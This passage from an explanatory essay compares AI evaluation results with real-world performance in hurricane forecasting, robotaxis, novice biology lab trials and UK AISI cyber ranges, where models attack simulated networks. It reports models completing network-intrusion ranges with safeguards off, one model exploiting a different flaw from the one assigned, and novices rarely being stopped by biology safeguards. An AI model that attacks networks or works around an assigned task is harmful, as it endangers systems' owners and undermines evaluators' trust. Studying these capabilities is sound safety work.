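|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 70 km | 9.3 knots | 9.4 knots |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 190 km | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 323 km | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 65 km | 7.9 knots | 8.6 knots |
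| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 131 km | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 252 km | 14.2 knots | 16.7 knots |

DeepMind's three-day track errors were 18% smaller than the official ones in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific, and about 35% smaller than the European model's in both oceans. At five days, its advantage over the European model was 90 km in the eastern Pacific but only about 3 km in the Atlantic. A test reported before the season had found an advantage of 140 km, but it used the European ensemble rather than the single forecast used here, so the figures are not directly comparable. The Atlantic result also rests on just 59 forecasts of a few storms, so luck could explain much of it.

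Results from the next season support that explanation. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, while its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones.

The Center's staff could see DeepMind's forecasts before issuing their own, so the official scores already include some of the AI's benefit. The forecasters also give up some accuracy for consistency, because a city cannot reverse an evacuation every six hours. DeepMind had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell in 2026, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts shifted far more between updates than the official ones. Track error is therefore a surrogate endpoint for a forecast's usefulness, which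 also depends on consistency.

News reports tend to focus on single storms. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models initially forecast a track toward south-eastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model forecast a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there. This single success could be hand-picked. The Center's season totals are better evidence because they include the storms that a model got wrong.

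### Why the early tests transferred

The model received almost the same information in the tests as in live use. One difference was the source of each storm's starting position, which the tests took from records that experts had corrected afterwards and the live system took from estimates made at the time. The tests and live use also shared the same outcomes, a storm's position and wind speed, which matter to forecasters and which a computer can score automatically. The Center could score the model's answers without anyone interpreting them first, whereas patients had to interpret what the medical chatbots told them.

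Individual forecasting errors also do limited damage. A new forecast replaces a bad one after six hours, and forecasters can compare it with other models in the meantime. Over a season, a few large errors raise the average without making the model useless.

Outside checks supported the developer's results. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for Alet and colleagues' paper, one referee wrote that they had tested the live forecasts and found them better than existing models at predicting storms' strength and rapid strengthening. But the referee criticised the scoring rules, which count a case only if every model in the comparison predicts a storm. A model that misses many difficult storms can therefore still score well.

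The early tests were also informative about failures. In the 2023 tests, AI models forecast hurricanes' tracks well but their strength badly. The European Centre's own AI model did the same in 2025, beating the Centre's physics-based model on tracks but showing essentially no skill on strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) describes a remedy. Lowry reports that it cut the model's wind errors to a third of their previous size in tests on 2025 storms, but it has not yet been through a live season.

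### Rare storms and a warmer climate

A model can be accurate on average and still forecast unusual storms poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did badly on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

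Many early AI models also learned to minimise squared error, which favours a forecast of the average outcome. If a city has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 42°C, the forecast that minimises squared error is 38°C, so the model does not predict the extreme. Newer models avoid this by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested them on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, although the AI models still scored better on extremes overall.

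The newer models have made less progress on peak winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that one of Google DeepMind's models predicted the location of 2025 storms better than the European ensemble in about 90% of cases, but the peak winds read from its weather maps were still too low. The study left out 12 of the 53 storms because the forecasts detected them too rarely, so the 90% may not apply to the hardest cases. *FAST-ML* (2026) describes a model that combines physics with machine learning and came closer than DeepMind's to the peak strength of some Atlantic storms.

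Climate change could make old training data misleading. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three AI models on simulated weather from 2049, in a world 2.9°C warmer than before industrialisation. The models forecast temperature about as accurately as they did for 2023. But two models' forecasts drifted back towards the cooler climate of their training data, by 0.4°C and 0.7°C over ten days. The third model's forecasts showed no overall drift only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. The experiment did not test hurricanes, and developers can retrain a model long before the climate changes that much.

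### Driverless cars since 2007

In November 2007 the American military research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge at a disused air base in California. Eleven robot cars had to drive about 60 miles in six hours, obeying traffic rules and sharing the streets with one another and with human-driven cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won. The robot cars could merge, park and take turns at junctions, but the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Two of them had a minor collision.

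Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles, with people ready to take over. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who had helped lead the Carnegie Mellon team and then ran Google's project, said he hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that his company would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

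Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for a small service in one city, and off by much more for most people. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

The early drives showed that a car could handle many ordinary situations. They could not show that it would handle nearly all of them. If a car crashes once every 1,000 miles on average, its chance of completing a 60-mile course without a crash is:

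e^(−60/1,000) = 94%

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, RAND) gives an American benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. The imaginary car would crash about 500 times as often as the average driver and would still usually finish the course. Hurricane researchers could discard three absurd forecasts because a person would have ignored them, but a driverless car has no driver to override its absurd decisions.

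To show with 95% confidence that its event rate is lower than the human rate, a driverless car must travel a distance of 3 divided by the human rate without a single event. This is the same 3/n rule used earlier for drug harms.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Equivalent in 60-mile courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26,000 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65,000 |
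| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 4.6 million |

Even these distances are optimistic. A car with half the death rate of human-driven cars would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so its developer would usually need to drive further to demonstrate its safety. The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence, because the driver may prevent crashes that the car would have had on its own.

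### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to support conclusions about injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 85% lower (confidence interval 39% to 99%). The company later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles, through September 2025. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

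These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads they use. They do not show how the cars would perform in heavy snow or on unfamiliar rural roads. The record is too short to compare death rates reliably. At the benchmark rate in the table, human drivers would cause only 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so one death more or less would greatly change the comparison.

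Cars that share software can also fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. The same month, the company recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in several places. One serious failure can end a programme. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

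### How often a system has to succeed

The same success rate can be excellent for one task and useless for another. If an AI system gets 99% of its decisions right, that is very good for a forecaster, provided the mistakes are moderate and a new forecast soon follows. But if a car makes 1,000 safety-critical decisions, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. To have a 99% chance, it would need to get 99.999% of individual decisions right.

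| What the task requires | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Success on average | Forecasting hurricanes | Scores on a large, representative sample |
| One success | Finding a mathematical proof | One result that someone has checked |
| Success almost every time | Driving with nobody at the wheel | A record long enough to reveal very rare failures |

A system that usually fails can still be useful if one success is enough and the failures do little harm. A mathematician, for example, can discard 99 bad proofs to get one good one. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success. A car company can't tolerate the same failure rate, because the harm from a crash can't be discarded like a bad proof.

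Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of a demonstration that is almost identical to the finished product. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. Anyone can run the checker, so readers do not have to trust the AI or know how many attempts it made. A proof that passes remains valid even if the model never finds another. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and in 2024 they translated the problems into Lean by hand. One proof is also weak evidence of how often the system will solve other problems, but it is enough for a mathematician who needed only that theorem.

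## Biology assistance for novices: from benchmark to laboratory

Correct advice about a laboratory experiment only helps someone who can carry it out, whereas a machine-checked proof needs no further work. In early 2025, AI models began to answer questions about such experiments better than most experts. This raised the possibility that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.

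### The virology benchmark

The result that caused the most concern came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. METR's Luca Righetti reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The experts answered about 22% of the questions correctly, and the best models of the time about 45%.

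These scores look low because the marking is strict. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain, each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones and no others. Suppose a question has five statements, and someone has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly:

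- at 74% per statement, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.74⁵ = 22%
- at 85% per statement, it is 0.85⁵ = 44%

A model could therefore score twice as high as an expert while correctly judging only 11 more statements out of every 100. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The virologists who wrote the benchmark's questions left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the benchmark measures knowledge relevant to misuse, rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The benchmark is a surrogate endpoint for what a novice could do with a model's help. Published scores may also cover different parts of the benchmark. Beam's results, for example, leave out the 172 questions that require images.

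### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers strengthened their safeguards partly because of tests like this one. Anthropic had set a threshold for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and the company's small trials with novices had also found gains. Because of these results, Anthropic added precautionary safeguards in May 2025, which mainly block help with long, complete weapons projects. It said it might remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

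A month later, OpenAI executives predicted that some successors to o3 would reach the company's High level for biology, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as High. The company acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) made a stronger claim, reporting that the classification meant the model could give novices such help.

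Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. But nobody had yet run a large trial of whether novices with a model could do the laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology.

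The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Over the next eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff provided the laboratory and materials but no technical instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

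Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four people in that group later reported that they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

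The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

AI may have helped people grow cells, although chance could explain the difference between the full groups (P = 0.059). The difference was statistically significant among people who attended regularly (P = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because the groups may have missed sessions for different reasons. AI users also completed this task about six days earlier.

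Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The team added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

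The most consistent sign of uplift was that AI users got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group for 21 of them. The exception was an important step, successfully completing the DNA task. For each task, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people progress. The steps are not independent evidence, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it.

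### What nine successes can show

The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only nine people completed the core tasks.

If the AI group had succeeded twice as often as the internet group, with 10 successes to 5, the result would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes, or 17%, to reach significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

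The result is much more informative about how many novices could finish with these models' help. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from roughly 2% to 13%, far below the 40% the designers assumed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws a similarly limited conclusion, that a large effect was unlikely. A doubling from 6.6% to 13% would still matter if many people were trying.

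### Novices at a computer and in a smaller laboratory study

AI helped novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task, either with or without AI.

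AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.4. On the virology benchmark, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. About nine in ten AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

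The best models often scored higher alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI and 32.5% for experts. The novices evidently failed to use some of the models' ability. AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for it, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the right method.

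These tests scored only the answers. Active Site's participants had to choose a correct answer, follow it for days and notice when something had gone wrong. They could lose some of the benefit of AI assistance at each step, as happened when members of the public used medical chatbots.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had suggested that some uplift might carry over to laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, and the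 paper is inconsistent about whether two or three people in the internet group had succeeded after a second attempt.

The Los Alamos team recommends using tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because a trial cannot detect uplift if most of the comparison group succeeds. Active Site encountered the opposite problem. If very few people in either group finish, a trial cannot distinguish moderate uplift from none. The Los Alamos team also suggests dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would reduce this problem.

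### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the results. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The last column is the ratio of the two figures before it.

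| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small. The virologists' forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. Their largest error was overestimating what beginners could do without AI, perhaps because the work had become routine to them.

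The median forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high, well above the trial's interval of 2% to 13%. But the overall forecasts imply an uplift of 2.3 times, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that forecasters misjudged novices' ability than that they misjudged how much AI helps.

The institute also asked about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

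A small revision makes sense if the risk depends on more than success in the laboratory. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, and many possible outbreaks would not involve a novice. The forecasters applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%, about double the original figure. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

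### Where the DNA task went wrong

Many people assumed that the novices had failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing rather than reading. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the DNA task closely. The task began with a planning problem: participants had to choose the right components from a list and the right method for combining them. A model could solve this problem without anyone touching laboratory equipment.

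The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Many of them had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what each person did in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
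| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people with a workable choice of components succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 people with a workable plan on the new count (41%). About half of those who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked regardless of their skill, and the models had often given them bad advice.

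For the 60 people who requested materials, the overall success rate is the product of two parts:

chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying it out = 29/60 × 12/29 = 20%

If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% had still carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. The breakdown also does not show how many people in the internet group made the same planning mistakes, so it cannot be converted directly into an estimate of uplift.

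Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but the team did not run a new trial with people, so the study does not show how many more novices would succeed.

Other SecureBio researchers doubt that missing hands-on skill offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people often use “tacit knowledge” to mean both basic laboratory techniques, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They point out that about 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

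The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected novices to find difficult. But students normally have teachers and teammates, while Active Site's novices worked alone. Fewer than one in 15 of them completed all three core tasks.

### Overstated, understated or out of date

The virology benchmark probably overstated the danger from novices using mid-2025 models, since Active Site's result was much less alarming. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions in technical language, while novices often do not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique better than text can. High scores on knowledge tests also did not guarantee good advice. Active Site had chosen the models partly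 for their results on a benchmark about assembling DNA, but they still gave wrong answers on that task.

The trial may instead have understated what people could do with the same models. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Participants could work only during the sessions and had no specialised software built around the models. Someone more determined, or better at using AI, might have achieved more. Yet people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Extra use alone may not have helped, or the people who struggled most may have asked the most questions.

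Other conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt. Participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and they completed the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. These conditions could raise success rates in both groups, so the trial's estimate of uplift could be too high or too low. Hong and colleagues warn against using that estimate as a worst case.

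For decisions about current models, the age of the result matters more than either bias. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and its results came out six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that newer models correct some of the errors that held participants back. The trial is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards on 2026 models, but the reanalysis is not enough to show that those models provide large uplift.

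The internet group's success rate should stay useful for longer, because it measures what novices can do without AI. Experts disagreed widely about this before the trial. If a later trial with similar tasks finds that 25% of AI users succeed, researchers will have a much better idea of how unusual that is.

The trial suggests that the models of summer 2025 did not give novices a large advantage, so the stronger safeguards that developers adopted that year may have been unnecessary as far as novices are concerned. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had this evidence when it acted, and the results came too late to guide decisions about the models in the trial.

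### Experts or novices

Some critics think trials with novices test the wrong people. People with training know what to ask and can recognise bad advice, so better models should help them before they help novices. By the time novices can complete the work, AI may have been giving dangerous help to people with some expertise for years. Past attackers also had relevant training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist.

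Novices are worth studying because they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if they could. That would be 300 people in a country of 300 million, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. For the two groups to pose equal risk, an expert attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This is plausible while novices almost never succeed, but even a small rise in their chances could make them the greater risk. The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want to attack, which the anthrax case gives some reason to doubt.

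Developers' thresholds cover help for both novices and experts. OpenAI's High level for biology covers help for novices, while its Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The published laboratory evidence is narrower, since Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited novices.

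Righetti notes that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established task, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly in experience, so two small groups may not be comparable. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results. Researchers would have to find tasks of equal difficulty.

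### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site paper, does not think developers can run a long trial before every release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether benchmark scores predict uplift. Developers would still use benchmarks for models released between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that the virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another leading biology benchmark $2.9 million. He thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed a team of four for more than a year.

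This would start to build the record needed to test trial-level surrogacy, but two trials a year would give only ten data points after five years. Each result would also need to be more precise than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. They could reduce this number by choosing tasks that about half of novices can finish, or by measuring progress through the steps.

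The benchmarks would have to remain difficult too. If every new model scores near the maximum, differences in scores cannot predict differences in uplift.

Righetti's plan depends on the developer being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds unexpectedly large uplift from a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He advises companies to build and test those safeguards in advance, because they take months to develop. For a model that people can download, the developer would need the trial results before release.

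## Hacking ability: from exercises to real networks

An AI agent that works out how to break into a computer can also carry out the attack, whereas a novice with good advice about growing cells still has to grow them. Tests of hacking ability are therefore closer to real use than tests of biology advice. Researchers test hacking ability with isolated puzzles, benchmarks of known software flaws, simulated company networks and real products. A good result on any of these tests is evidence that a model could break into a real target, but it doesn't establish whether attackers will use the model or how much damage they will do.

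### Puzzles and known flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use software in ways its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of one. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must find and exploit a flaw in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

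A puzzle score is hard to convert into the chance of completing a whole attack. A model with one try at each of 32 steps, and a 73% chance of success at each, would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of that length in three attempts out of ten. Multiplying the puzzle scores together would have greatly underestimated its chances, because most of the steps were presumably easier than an expert puzzle and the model could retry a step that failed.

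Exploit benchmarks use real flaws that are already public. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to build an exploit for the unfixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

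OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits on the run) |

Memorised flaws are only one possible reason for Astra's 61-point drop. The original benchmark gives credit for partial progress and combines the results of five attempts, while the new one measures how often the model takes full control of the program. Some of the recent flaws may not allow full control, so a score of 100% on the new benchmark may be impossible.

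The original score overstated how reliably Astra could exploit a flaw it had not seen before and understated how much better Astra was than Sol. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original benchmark but 3.4 times as high on the new one, even using Sol's better figure. Astra also discovered and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, while taking the new test.

A similar problem confused an earlier debate about Mythos Preview, which some critics thought was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that scores on several of the benchmarks behind this comparison were close to the maximum, and that some results came from an early version of Mythos. When Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the released version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend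 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones is a weakly defended network of about 20 machines. AISI planted a 32-step route to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route. It completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

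A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has much stronger protections than the earlier ones and no planted route. The models' only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, shown here with the earlier ones.

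| AISI's report | Model | Network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

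An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. The 3/n rule for drug harms also works in reverse, so 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too consistent for that. AISI notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

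The attacks were also cheap. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 on the earlier ranges at about $85. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work that some news reports contrasted with the five hours went into building the network, not attacking it.

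AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, and its earlier forecasts had already proved too low. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, but the models released that April exceeded even the faster rate. In its report on the April test, AISI had said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. That was a fair reading of the test, but it soon became a poor guide to what the best available model could do.

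### What the test conditions change

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the ways Zero Energy differs from a real attack. Some of these differences make it easier than a real attack, and others make it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary user of the public model could do |
| No staff watched for attacks or responded to them | Overstates success against a monitored network |
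| A configuration mistake gave the models a head start | Overstates their ability to break in from outside |
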